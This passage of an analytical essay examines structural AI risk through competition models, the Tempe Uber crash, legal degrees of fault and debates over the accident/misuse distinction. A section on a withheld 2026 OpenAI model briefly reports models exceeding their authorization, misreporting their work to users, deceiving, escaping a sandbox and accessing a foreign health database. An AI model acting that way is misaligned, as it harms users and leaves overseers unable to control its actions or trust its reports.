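Zwetsloot and Dafoe said it remained to be seen how plausible this was. One reason for doubt is that the attacker has to find nearly every weapon at once. Suppose a country has eight missile submarines at sea and its enemy has a 90 per cent chance of locating each. If the chances are independent, the enemy locates all eight only 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43), and one surviving submarine could destroy many cities. The enemy must also sink the submarines before they move and destroy the mobile missiles at about the same time. The attacker therefore faces hurdles like those Wohlstetter described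 for a retaliatory force.

But the chances are probably not independent, because a method that finds one submarine is likely to find others of the same design. In the extreme case, the chance of finding all eight is the same as the chance of finding one, 90 per cent. Even if the chances are independent, small improvements matter a great deal when detection is already good. If the chance of finding each submarine rises to 99 per cent, the enemy finds all eight 92 per cent of the time.

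Navies keep secret how well they can hide and search, so outsiders have little evidence to judge by. The record so far is mildly reassuring. In *AI Governance*, a May 2022 handbook chapter with the same main title as his research agenda, Dafoe observed that decades of innovation had largely failed to upset mutual deterrence between the nuclear powers. He thought AI might be different because states could keep gaining from further advances for much longer than they had with nuclear weapons.

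However, the argument holds even if the tracking system does not work. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about the *fear* that nuclear forces could be insecure, and the generals of 1914 had shown how dangerous a false belief about weapons can be. A government that only suspects an enemy of following its submarines might prepare to launch on warning, which Iklé called accident prone. It might also use quieter submarines and decoys, which would make it safer without threatening anyone. The example shows how AI could make nuclear war more likely, but it gives no basis for estimating by how much.

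### The crash in Tempe

The article's other main example is about incentives affecting an AI system. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, commentators first blamed the "incredibly brittle" vision of self-driving cars, but investigations showed that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad compared with competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Raji and Dobbe later used the same crash as a case of unsafe exploration.

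The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, adopted its final report nine months after the article came out. The report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), confirms part of this account and shows that the rest is more complicated.

One of the car's two systems that could brake in an emergency was Volvo's, which was fitted at the factory and switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies gave technical reasons for this. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path across the road, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour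 in the other three.

The other was Uber's own. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles an hour. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movements, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. Its designers had not allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and then suppressed braking for another second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually.

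A rough calculation shows how much the misclassification mattered. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, so a car travelling at 44 miles an hour needed about 28 metres to stop. The car was some 110 metres away when the radar first detected Herzberg, but only about 23 metres away when the software registered an emergency. Braking at that point would have reduced the force of the collision and might have given her time to get clear, but it could not have stopped the car before it reached her. This gives the early commentators some support, since the car detected something in good time but the software failed to identify it or predict its path.

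The NTSB also reports the worry about false alarms. The roles of the competitors and the chief executive are harder to confirm, and the board mentions neither in its statement of probable cause. The first cause it gives is the failure of the safety driver, whose phone distracted her throughout the trip. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against the complacency that automation encourages as contributing causes, and attributes them all to an "inadequate safety culture". Commercial pressure may well have produced that culture, but a company can also neglect safety without unusual pressure.

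After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own software was driving. This supports Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument, because engineers could evidently solve the technical conflict once the company gave it priority.

Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, used an image close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's when he called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car Crash Death*, 2019). The NTSB recommended that the federal road safety agency require a safety report from every company testing such cars on public roads, and that Arizona make companies apply before they test. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would expect these remedies, since they change the rules for all companies together. But Uber made most of the decisions that led to the crash and could have prevented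 it by itself at several points, so the crash is an awkward example of a risk that one actor cannot change.

### Engines, shifting power and value erosion

Dafoe returned to the subject in a September 2020 essay, this time using the combustion engine as his example. The engine contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombing and climate change, and he argued that it is hard to blame such harms on the negligence or malice of any one person or group. This is convincing for sprawl and climate change, which grew out of millions of ordinary journeys. Blitzkrieg fits less well because Hitler's government launched those attacks on purpose, although nobody had planned the advantage that engines gave to attackers.

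The essay also connected structural risk with a disagreement about what AI is. Many people who worried about extreme risks imagined a single machine far more intelligent than any human. If they are right, the people to influence are the few who may build it. Dafoe saw value in this view but thought it was also important to consider AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, or as an ecology of many different systems. If AI develops in either way, both the danger and the opportunities to reduce it are spread across many more situations.

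He added that technology can also lead to war by shifting power from one state to another, which undermines bargains that rested on the old balance. Fearon and Powell had analysed this as a commitment problem. The 2019 article had concentrated on forces that become vulnerable. Hiding the submarines better would help with that, but would do little to reassure a country that expects AI to make its rival much stronger in ten years.

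The essay's most general idea was value erosion, which Dafoe had named in the 2018 research agenda. Competitors who can gain an advantage by giving up some safety will be tempted to do so, and the same applies to anything else they value, such as privacy or equality. In the long run, the organizations and practices that survive may be the ones best suited to competing, whether or not they are good for anyone.

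A standard model of contests makes the mechanism clear. Two companies compete for a prize worth 100. Each gives up something it values in order to improve its chances, and its probability of winning is its share of the total that both give up. If the first gives up *x* and the second *y*, the first can expect

100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

A company gains by giving up a little more as long as 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)² is greater than 1. If both companies behave alike, they stop at *x* = *y* = 25. Together they have then given up 50, half the value of the prize, and each still wins half the time, as it would if both had given up only 1. Dafoe cites this result in the handbook chapter, where he discusses races between great powers.

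His main model there is a war of attrition, in which each side accepts more and more risk until one gives in. Under the usual simplifying assumptions, each side's average loss is a third of what the prize is worth to an average player. Dafoe concludes that a leader who valued winning the AI race as highly as avoiding nuclear war should be willing to accept up to a 33 per cent chance of such a war. "Up to" is misleading, because the third is an average and a leader who wanted the prize more would accept a higher risk. Dafoe expects real races to be worse than the model. Leaders may be overconfident or feel that their honour is at stake, and each may believe that its own AI programme is safer than its rival's. In that case each side thinks it is only matching the other's recklessness, and both take greater risks.

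The evidence for value erosion outside such models is thinner. Dafoe cites notes Mark Zuckerberg prepared for an appearance before Congress, in which he planned to say that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. This appeal to foreign competition doesn't show that competition left anyone without a choice, and Zuckerberg had other reasons to want his company kept whole. Competition can also protect a value. Car makers advertise safety because some buyers will pay for it, so competition puts pressure mainly on the kinds of safety that don't help sell the product, such as the safety of people who never bought it.

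Dafoe answers the common objection that life has improved over the long run despite military and economic competition. He argues that earlier upheavals, such as the adoption of farming, did not obviously make people better off. The gains since the industrial revolution may have come because machines made human labour more productive, so that powerful states needed educated and reasonably free citizens. If AI replaces more labour than it assists, states will need their citizens less and the trend could reverse. This is a good answer to anyone who extends the last two centuries into the future, but it depends on a forecast about labour that may be wrong.

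### The political scientists' share

There is much stronger evidence that the structural perspective came from security thinking than that the misuse or accident categories did. Zwetsloot and Dafoe both came to AI from the study of politics. Dafoe had earlier studied, among other subjects, why democracies rarely fight one another, and his agenda recommends a syllabus Zwetsloot compiled on AI and international security. Their first question about a new technology was whether it makes defence look like attack, which is one of Jervis's two variables. The other, the balance between offence and defence, appears in their discussion of cyberspace.

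Dafoe made the influence explicit in 2020, when he cited Jervis on the offence-defence balance and Powell on shifts in power. In the handbook chapter he named anarchy and the security dilemma and cited Fearon. These later citations cannot prove what the authors had in mind in 2019, since writers may find sources that support an argument after making it. But in August 2018 Dafoe was already writing that AI might bring first-strike advantages and power shifts that tempt a state into preventive war, or crises so fast that they lead to inadvertent war. He had almost certainly read the theorists of the subject by then.

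Dafoe also drew on the history of nuclear arms control. When Wiblin asked whether his work simply continued earlier research on technologies such as nuclear weapons, Dafoe said it was "part of that conversation" but "not just a continuation". He and his colleagues had read a good deal about the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. He thought AI would be harder to control than atomic energy, because it is far more useful in peacetime and its dangerous uses are harder to separate from the rest.

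Security studies was only one of several sources for the structural perspective. Zwetsloot and Dafoe appealed to social scientists and historians in general, who study how bad outcomes "from climate change to segregation to war" can come about without anyone wanting them. The contrast between structure and agency is common to all the social sciences. Economists study monopoly and the displacement of workers, as well as the externalities discussed in the 2018 agenda. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute had earlier modelled how a close race might lead AI developers to neglect safety, and both Maas and Dafoe cited their model. The segregation example, however, may come from a strategist. In 1971 Schelling showed that neighbourhoods can become sharply divided even if residents have only a mild preference for neighbours like themselves, though the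 article does not mention him.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used "structure" in a sense much closer to Jervis's than to that of Waltz, who excluded technology from it. They counted the incentives a technology creates as part of the structure, and they applied the word both to an engineer's worries about his career and to the fears of a nuclear-armed state.

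## Does changing one actor change the risk?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe assumed that many dangers would stay much the same if any one agent behaved better, and Google DeepMind has since included a version of this idea in its definition of structural risk. A risk can meet this condition to a greater or lesser degree, as a simple example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose ten developers are each about to release a powerful AI system. Each skips a safety check with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and one skipped check is enough to cause a disaster. Disaster is avoided only if all ten carry out the check, so the risk is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 per cent. Making one developer perfectly careful lowers it only to 99.8 per cent. Now suppose something eases the pressure on all ten, so that each skips the check with probability 0.05. The risk falls to 40 per cent, even though none of them is perfectly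 careful.

With only two developers, the risk starts at 75 per cent. Reforming one of them cuts it to 50 per cent, a clear reduction, though easing the pressure on both still works better.

| Number of developers | Each skips with probability 0.5 | One of them becomes perfectly careful | Each skips with probability 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 75% | 14% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 40% |

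The effect of changing one actor also depends on how evenly the danger is spread. If one of the ten developers skips the check half the time and the other nine skip it only once in a hundred, the risk is 54 per cent. If the careless developer never skipped it, the risk would fall below 9 per cent. So even in an industry with many companies, one company can be responsible for most of the danger, as one largely was for the crash in Tempe.

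The value of a reform also depends on what the other developers do. The first of the ten developers to reform lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. If nine have already reformed, the same reform by the last one lowers it from 50 per cent to zero.

The example leaves out how developers respond to one another. A careful company may lose customers to a careless one, in which case its reform achieves even less than in the example. Or it may show regulators that the check is affordable, and achieve more. The test also needs a rule about who counts as an actor. A legislature is a single actor that can change everyone's incentives, so if the test is read literally, a danger that one legislature could remove is not structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended legislation as a remedy, so they must have meant the actors who produce the danger, not those who regulate them.

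### The model OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a planned release while its rivals were free to carry on, which makes the decision a good case for the test. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model was less lazy but not good enough at staying within its authorization or at telling users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception than in the model's predecessor. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) explains that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour.

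The test gives different results for two risks. The first is that this particular model would deceive its users or exceed their instructions. OpenAI removed most of that risk by itself, although the model could still misbehave inside the company. The second is that some company will release a system that people cannot control. Only a few companies can build the most advanced systems, so this risk is closer to the table's row for three developers than to its row for ten. One company's restraint reduces this second risk but leaves most of it in place.

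OpenAI had already acted alone that August, when it paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. A month later its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed with staff whether rival laboratories might pause together. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that they might find it hard to agree. By December, according to the news summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company was arguing that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. It proposed a series of shared limits, and developers would have to show at each one that their safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI has also promised to press for international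 standards on when development should slow or stop. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended collective remedies of this kind.

A company's own account of competitive pressure deserves some caution, because the company may benefit commercially from rules that bind its rivals. Its written policies are better evidence. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urged Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic may have had reasons other than competition, but a company can abandon a safeguard that rests only on its own promise whenever it chooses.

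Still, OpenAI held the model back without waiting for its rivals to do the same. This would be hard to explain if competition left companies no choice. OpenAI may have done so because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product. Paying customers would suffer first, and they can go elsewhere, so competition may even have favoured the decision.

### When competition rewards safety

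A reader made a similar point in the comments on Dafoe's 2020 essay. The reader wrote that buyers of cars and baby products pay extra for safety, and that competition reduces safety mainly when buyers think the improvement is too small to be worth the price. Someone else pointed out that car makers had taken decades to fit seat belts as standard. The first reader replied that only 2 per cent of Ford buyers had taken the $27 seat belt option. On this view, the makers were giving their customers what they wanted.

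The reader agreed with Dafoe that competition would probably make AI less safe, but for a different reason, that an unsafe system harms third parties. The reader thought AI safety would not be a big problem if advanced AI endangered only its developers and their customers.

Dafoe replied that he had meant the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world, not that of a customer choosing a product. Competition encourages any safety that helps a company win, so he was worried about the safety that contributes nothing to performance. He described competitive pressure as a slope, meaning how much a company's chance of winning rises as it invests more while its rivals' investment stays the same. The slope is flat in a lottery, or when one company is far ahead, and can be steep when two are close. As pressure increases, some competitors drop out and the rest give up more to win.

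He also denied that the problem requires third parties. In another invented example, two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning. Skipping a safety check raises a company's chance by 10 percentage points and lowers its rival's by the same amount, so the company that skips gains 10. It also creates a 5 per cent risk of an accident that would cost that company 100, an expected loss of 5. Each company therefore does better by skipping, whatever the other does. If both skip, their chances are even again and each is worse off by 5 than if neither had skipped, although the accidents would harm nobody else.

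If each accident also cost bystanders 900, the expected cost of a skipped check would be 50, and a law that made the companies pay for all the damage would stop both from skipping. The same law would do nothing without bystanders, because the companies already bear the whole cost of their accidents. In that case, they would need an agreement both could trust, or a regulator that forbade skipping.

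The dispute affects the choice of remedy, but the two sides are closer on causes than they first appear. Dafoe accepted that harm to outsiders can make a race much worse. He also described the race itself as an externality, since anything that raises one competitor's chance of winning lowers another's. The reader's point about outsiders is probably more important for AI that could harm millions of people who never chose to use it. Dafoe's point about competition explains why making developers bear their own losses might not be enough.

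An actor's incentive to take risks also depends on how much a lead is worth. An article in Lawfare argues that the AI competition between the United States and China has no finish line and that a temporary lead brings minimal rewards, because technologies spread quickly to other countries able to build them. If both governments believed this, they would have less reason to take risks to be first. A government that expects a decisive and permanent victory will take more risks, even if it is wrong.

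### Old races and their remedies

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI arms races an old problem. American clothing factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mines all went through periods when companies competed by neglecting safety. Customers and workers could not easily judge the dangers, and much of the harm fell on people outside the companies' ownership. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such races end once regulation makes companies bear the consequences themselves. Governments can do this through inspections, liability for damage, or labels that inform buyers.

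Narayanan and Kapoor's main AI example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which deployed its cars cautiously, led the industry in safety and did well in the market. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, whose test car killed Elaine Herzberg, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these results. They contrast the cars with social media, where TikTok pushed competitors to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms. A crash quickly damages the reputation of the company responsible, but researchers still dispute how much harm a recommendation algorithm does. As a result, neither customers nor regulators have done much to discipline social media companies.

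The contrast helps predict when competition will protect people. But a handful of companies is a small sample, and Cruise fell behind largely because the authorities revoked its licence, so the case shows how competition works under a regulator. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* is gloomier about the same industry, predicting that companies will cut corners to reach the market quickly unless there are clear standards and enough regulation. Waymo has had problems too. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* describes a 2026 federal investigation into Waymo cars repeatedly passing stopped school buses. The company issued a recall, and officials in Austin reported further incidents after an earlier software update.

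Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason to expect a similar race between countries, because a country that regulates badly will suffer most of the accidents itself. They point out that states raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. Their argument is less reassuring for AI systems that act over the internet, because these can cause accidents in other countries. In one failure the Milwaukee Sun mentioned, a model from OpenAI, an American company, accessed the database of Australia's health system.

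Two other assumptions limit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They exclude military AI, including Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example, the hunt for missile submarines. They also expect people to adopt AI slowly for important tasks, which would give regulators time to act. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that advanced AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for commercial products in a country with a competent regulator. Even there, they want to change the rules for a whole industry, as supporters of the structural argument recommend, instead of relying on one company to improve. They mainly disagree with those supporters about how new and difficult the problem is.

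### A category or a way of looking

If the one-actor test comes in degrees, it cannot draw a sharp line around a class of risks. Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone had already noticed that people used the term for different things, and in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) they argued that structure is first of all a perspective. Since an analyst can look for structural causes in any risk, they argued, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. They suggested asking instead how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, and how much changing them would reduce it compared with other measures. In the ten-developer example, easing the pressure removes about 60 percentage points of risk and reforming one developer removes a tenth of a point, and we can compare the two without deciding whether the risk is structural.

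They still found it useful to describe two classes of risk that the structural perspective brings out, following the two directions of influence in the 2019 article. The first is AI risks with structural causes, which arise when incentives lead competent, well-meaning people to act dangerously. For example, researchers may publish a language model because it helps their reputation, and others may then use it for mass misinformation. Companies may also hand more and more control to AI systems because companies that refuse cannot compete. The second is dangers outside AI that AI makes worse. AI might speed up risky biotechnology, or help large companies coordinate their work so well that markets become more monopolistic.

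Both classes overlap with the older categories. The misinformation example is also misuse, whereas the gradual surrender of control need not involve malice or incompetence. Clarke and Whittlestone allowed that someone could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but warned that its boundaries would be vague. In a later comment, one of them doubted that even this much classification was worthwhile. The commenter argued that things go wrong through ill intent, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, so assigning each case to whichever cause "mostly" applies seemed confusing and unnecessary.

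Kyle Kilian of the Transformative Futures Institute nevertheless built a larger classification. In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) he divided structural risks into three classes:

- **Antecedent structural causes** are existing customs and pressures that make AI dangerous. Programmers are used to publishing their work openly, for instance, and this custom may lead a company to release a model whose faults nobody has found yet. It cannot recall the model afterwards.
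- **Antecedent AI system causes** work in the other direction, with AI changing society. Kilian's examples include recommendation algorithms that draw people towards extreme content and better sensors that expose nuclear forces.
- **Deleterious feedback loops** are cycles in which each response provokes the next. China removed barriers between civilian and military research, which increased American distrust. The United States then restricted exports of advanced chips, and this encouraged smuggling and hastened China's efforts to make its own.

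The first two classes are close to Clarke and Whittlestone's, as Kilian acknowledges. The feedback loop is the more valuable addition, because a list of separate causes can leave out a danger that grows as each side reacts to the other. It closely resembles Jervis's security dilemma and Schelling's nervous gunmen. But it does not work well as a third class. Kilian writes that all structural risks involve feedback loops, so a feedback loop cannot distinguish some structural risks from others. He also lists the use of AI to design a biological weapon under system causes, although it is plainly misuse. He admits that sorting causes this way is something of a chicken-and-egg problem, and that structural risks "can be framed more clearly as a perspective".

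Kilian also proposes an index of the forces behind these risks. It would cover how fast AI is spreading, how far businesses and armed forces have integrated it, whether policy is getting better or worse, and how dependent people and organizations have become on AI. Analysts would convert each measure to a common scale, such as 1 to 100, and combine them into a total. Kilian does not claim that the total would measure any specific risk, but it would still be hard to interpret. A country that adopts AI quickly under good laws might score the same as one that adopts it slowly under bad laws, although the two need different policies.

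His proposal for simulations is more promising. Researchers would give companies, states and criminals simple rules of behaviour and run the model hundreds or thousands of times. They could then run the one-actor test as an experiment by changing one company's rule and seeing how much difference it made. The result would depend on the rules they chose, but other researchers could at least see those rules and argue about them.

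### Gains and costs

The structural idea gives people more places to intervene. Suppose a company releases a model that it has not tested properly. An engineer will want better tests. Someone who thinks structurally will also ask who set the release date, what rivals had announced, whether the company would have to pay for any damage, and whether its employees lose anything by raising doubts. Some of these conditions are much easier to change than the model. Kilian, for example, prefers pauses at chosen milestones to a complete halt in large training runs, because such pauses take account of companies' economic incentives.

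The idea also explains why collective remedies can be worth negotiating. A rule that made all ten developers less careless, even if it worked imperfectly, would reduce the risk far more than perfect conduct by one of them. The idea also gives a role to economists, historians and political scientists, who would have little to contribute to a technical problem such as keeping a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase.

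One problem with the term "structural" is that it is vague. Kilian refers to researchers who believe that most AI risks are inherently structural. If they are right, calling a risk structural does little to help a government or laboratory decide what to work on first. Treating structure as a perspective avoids this problem, but then structure does not belong in a list with accidents and misuse, where most people now put it.

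Structural risks are also hard to act on in time. Justin, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the only way to reduce them is to understand them well in advance. But in the same post, he describes how the economist William Stanley Jevons badly misjudged fossil fuels, fearing that Britain would run out of coal and not foreseeing that burning it would change the climate. Early action against AI's structural risks could just as easily target the wrong danger. This is a reason to prefer measures that would help in many circumstances, such as reporting requirements, over measures that depend on one detailed forecast.

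The most serious drawback concerns responsibility. Justin defines structural risks as those in which harm accumulates from many events and nobody in particular can be blamed, giving petroleum as the classic example. This differs from the one-actor test, which is about whether the danger would remain if one actor behaved better. Blame depends on what that actor did and knew. In the ten-developer example, every developer that knowingly skips the check is at fault, even though reforming any one of them would hardly reduce the risk. If people confuse the two ideas, each of the ten developers can excuse itself by saying, truthfully, that its own restraint would lower the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point.

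## Cases between the categories: negligence, accepted risk and misaligned systems

Each of the ten careless developers knows that skipping the check could cause a disaster, and none of them wants one. They are not misusing AI, because they have no harmful purpose, but calling the disaster an "accident" makes it sound like bad luck. The line between misuse and accidents depends on a yes-or-no question about intention, while lawyers have long recognized more than two degrees of intent.

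### Five degrees of fault

A comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's post lists five legal categories of harm, from intent down to accident. A person acts with intent if he wants the harm, and with oblique intent if he doesn't want it but knows it will follow. The textbook case of oblique intent is a man who blows up an airliner to claim the insurance on his cargo. He would be glad if the passengers survived, but he knows they won't. A reckless person knows there is a chance of harm and goes ahead, while a negligent one overlooks a danger he should have noticed. An accident is harm that nobody could have expected the person to foresee.

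Suppose a company runs a model that rations a city's electricity during shortages, and the model cuts off a hospital.

| Degree of fault | What the company wanted or knew | Nearest AI category |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | It set the model to cut off the hospital | Misuse |
| Oblique intent | It set the model to cut off a whole district to save money, knowing the hospital was there | Misuse, if any unethical use counts |
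| Recklessness | Its tests showed that the model sometimes cut off hospitals, and it went ahead | Accident |
| Negligence | It never tested the model in a shortage | Accident |
| Accident | It tested carefully, and the fault was one that no reasonable test would have found | Accident |

The AI category of accidents covers the last three rows, although they call for different responses. Better research might prevent the failure in the bottom row, whereas the reckless company ignored research it already had.

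A person can knowingly take a risk without being reckless or negligent. A surgeon knows that some patients will die during surgery, but operates because the alternative is worse. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for negligence as a formula. A person is at fault for omitting a precaution if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. If a safety check costs $2 million and would prevent a 1 per cent chance of a $500 million disaster, the expected loss is $5 million, so a company that skipped the check would be negligent under Hand's test.

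Competition complicates *B* because a delay can cost a company much more than it costs society. If the check also delays a release and costs the company $10 million in sales, the burden rises to $12 million and skipping the check seems reasonable. But if the customers buy from a rival instead, the rival gains most of what the company loses. A company that counts all its lost sales in *B* will therefore conclude too often that skipping a check is reasonable.

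The reader who objected to calling the Tempe crash an accident thought that Uber's engineers had put looking good ahead of safety, perhaps telling themselves that it would make little difference. If so, they were reckless. The NTSB found that Uber assessed its risks poorly, which sounds more like negligence. We would have to know what the engineers believed when they built in the delay before braking to decide which it was.

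### Krueger's objection and the replies

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at Cambridge, asked people to stop dividing risks this way without caveats. ("X-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction.) He expected companies to deploy AI recklessly or negligently unless regulation stopped them, because much of the harm would fall on others. He argued that calling the result an accident excuses developers who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. He objected to "misuse" because it suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world. Almost nobody wants that, in his view, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He thought most existential risk from AI was structural, like climate change.

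Several readers understood the word "accident" differently from Krueger. John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, associated it with industrial accidents, which often involve a painfully obvious risk that nobody fixed. Rohin Shah of DeepMind pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse than "accident" did, because it suggests that no particular person or organization did wrong. Krueger called this a good point but worried that talk of accidents would lead people to think developers only had to be more careful, when their incentives would keep pushing them towards less caution.

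Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, gave the example of a driver who shuts his eyes for twenty seconds on a dare and accidentally drives through the front door of a shop. Nobody would take "accidentally" to mean that he was blameless. Byrnes also recalled that President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident assigned plenty of blame. But a reader reported that road safety specialists were dropping the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody is at fault.

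This part of the dispute is about the word "accident", and the evidence favours Krueger's critics, since engineers and investigators routinely use it for events they blame on somebody. Byrnes also had a practical reason for keeping a term like it. When he talked about AI killing everyone against its makers' wishes, newcomers kept assuming he meant that somebody would order it to. If the term were "recklessness risk" instead, Rob Bensinger pointed out in the same discussion, a researcher who doesn't feel reckless at work would conclude that the warning is for someone else.

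Krueger's main objection, however, was to dividing risks into accidents and misuse, and Byrnes came to agree with him. Byrnes imagined two countries that each use a highly capable AI to win a war, and everybody dies as a result. The generals on both sides wanted to win and their systems tried to help them, so he called it neither an accident nor misuse. Krueger added that no designer of those systems intended human extinction, so it is unclear whether the systems did what their designers wanted. He suggested thinking of intentions as incomplete specifications, which would make it hard to say, in some of the worst cases, whether the designers intended the outcome. Byrnes regarded such cases as exceptions. He thought an AI that seizes power and kills people is clearly doing something its designers never wanted.

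They also disagreed about what to do, and no change of vocabulary would settle that. Byrnes wanted researchers to write a manual for a team that wants to build a highly capable system without causing a catastrophe. Krueger objected that countries could instead agree never to build such systems, which he thought would be easier than agreeing to wait until it was safe. Byrnes doubted that anyone could put them off forever and answered that a delay would only postpone the need for the manual. Someone who thinks of the danger as an accident will probably see the manual as the natural remedy, which may be why Krueger argued so hard over the word.

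### Sorting risks by who is accountable

Five months later, *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) proposed a different scheme, which sorted large-scale risks from AI by accountability: whose actions lead to the risk, whether those actors are unified and whether they act deliberately. Critch and Russell complained that most technical research on such risks dealt with a single misaligned system.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the six types that result. The first is diffusion of responsibility, where so many people contribute to a harm that no one in particular answers for it. Two types cover mistakes, one where an AI system's effects are bigger than its makers expected and one where they are worse. In wilful indifference, the makers know about a harm and allow it because they are pursuing another goal, such as profit. The remaining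 two are weaponization by criminals and by states.

Krueger's selfish developer has its own category in this scheme, wilful indifference, which roughly corresponds to oblique intent and recklessness in law. The scheme also separates how many people are responsible from what they intended. The threefold scheme mixes the two, because accidents and misuse are about intention while structure is mostly about the number of people responsible. Number and intention can vary independently, since many companies can be reckless at once and a single company can do serious harm through an unforeseeable mistake.

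Chin separates such questions further, describing each risk along seven dimensions, including whether one agent or several cause it and whether the harm spreads to outsiders. But intent has only two values, so a company that ignored its own test results would count as "unintentional", just like one that had done everything right.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

Nuclear strategists had to think about accepted risk because they wanted to use it. A government cannot credibly threaten all-out nuclear war over a small island, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling described an alternative he called the threat that leaves something to chance. The government does something that might lead to war, such as sending warships into the middle of a rival's fleet. This creates, in Schelling's words, "a risk that one does not completely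 control", and leaves it to the rival to back down before anything goes wrong.

An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose an island is worth 5 to one state and 1 to the rival that holds it, and each would lose 100 in a nuclear war. Nobody believes the first state would choose to lose 100 to gain 5. But it might well send in ships that create a 2 per cent chance of war, because its expected loss from that risk is only 2. If the rival stays, it can expect 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100, or about −1, so it does better to leave.

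If war came anyway, it would not fit easily under accident or deliberate attack. A nervous captain might fire the first shot, and neither government would have wanted war. But the first state knowingly took the risk and counted on its rival to fear it. In legal terms this is closest to recklessness, unless what the state was defending justified the danger.

Like Schelling's government, a developer that releases a system of doubtful safety to keep up with its competitors knowingly exposes itself and everyone else to a disaster it does not want. But the developer does not use the danger for anything. Sending the ships puts pressure on the rival only because they might start a war, whereas the developer would lose nothing if its system became perfectly safe, and would probably be delighted. Schelling's government also needs its rival to notice the danger and have a way to end it. The developer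 would usually prefer that nobody noticed, and the public has no concession to make that would end the danger.

So the ordinary careless competitor is merely reckless. The comparison is closer when one side tries to make others drop out. As in Dafoe's war of attrition, a government might announce that it will build the most powerful AI whatever the danger, hoping its rival will decide that competing isn't worthwhile. The government would then benefit from the danger itself.

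A reckless competitor may still argue that its own restraint would change almost nothing. The Minnesota Supreme Court rejected a version of this argument in 1920. A railway had started a fire that joined other fires and burned a man's property in 1918, and it wanted to escape liability if the other fires would have burned the property anyway. The court held the railway liable if its fire was a substantial part of the cause. Under the same reasoning, none of the ten developers could use this excuse.

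### Systems that work against their developers

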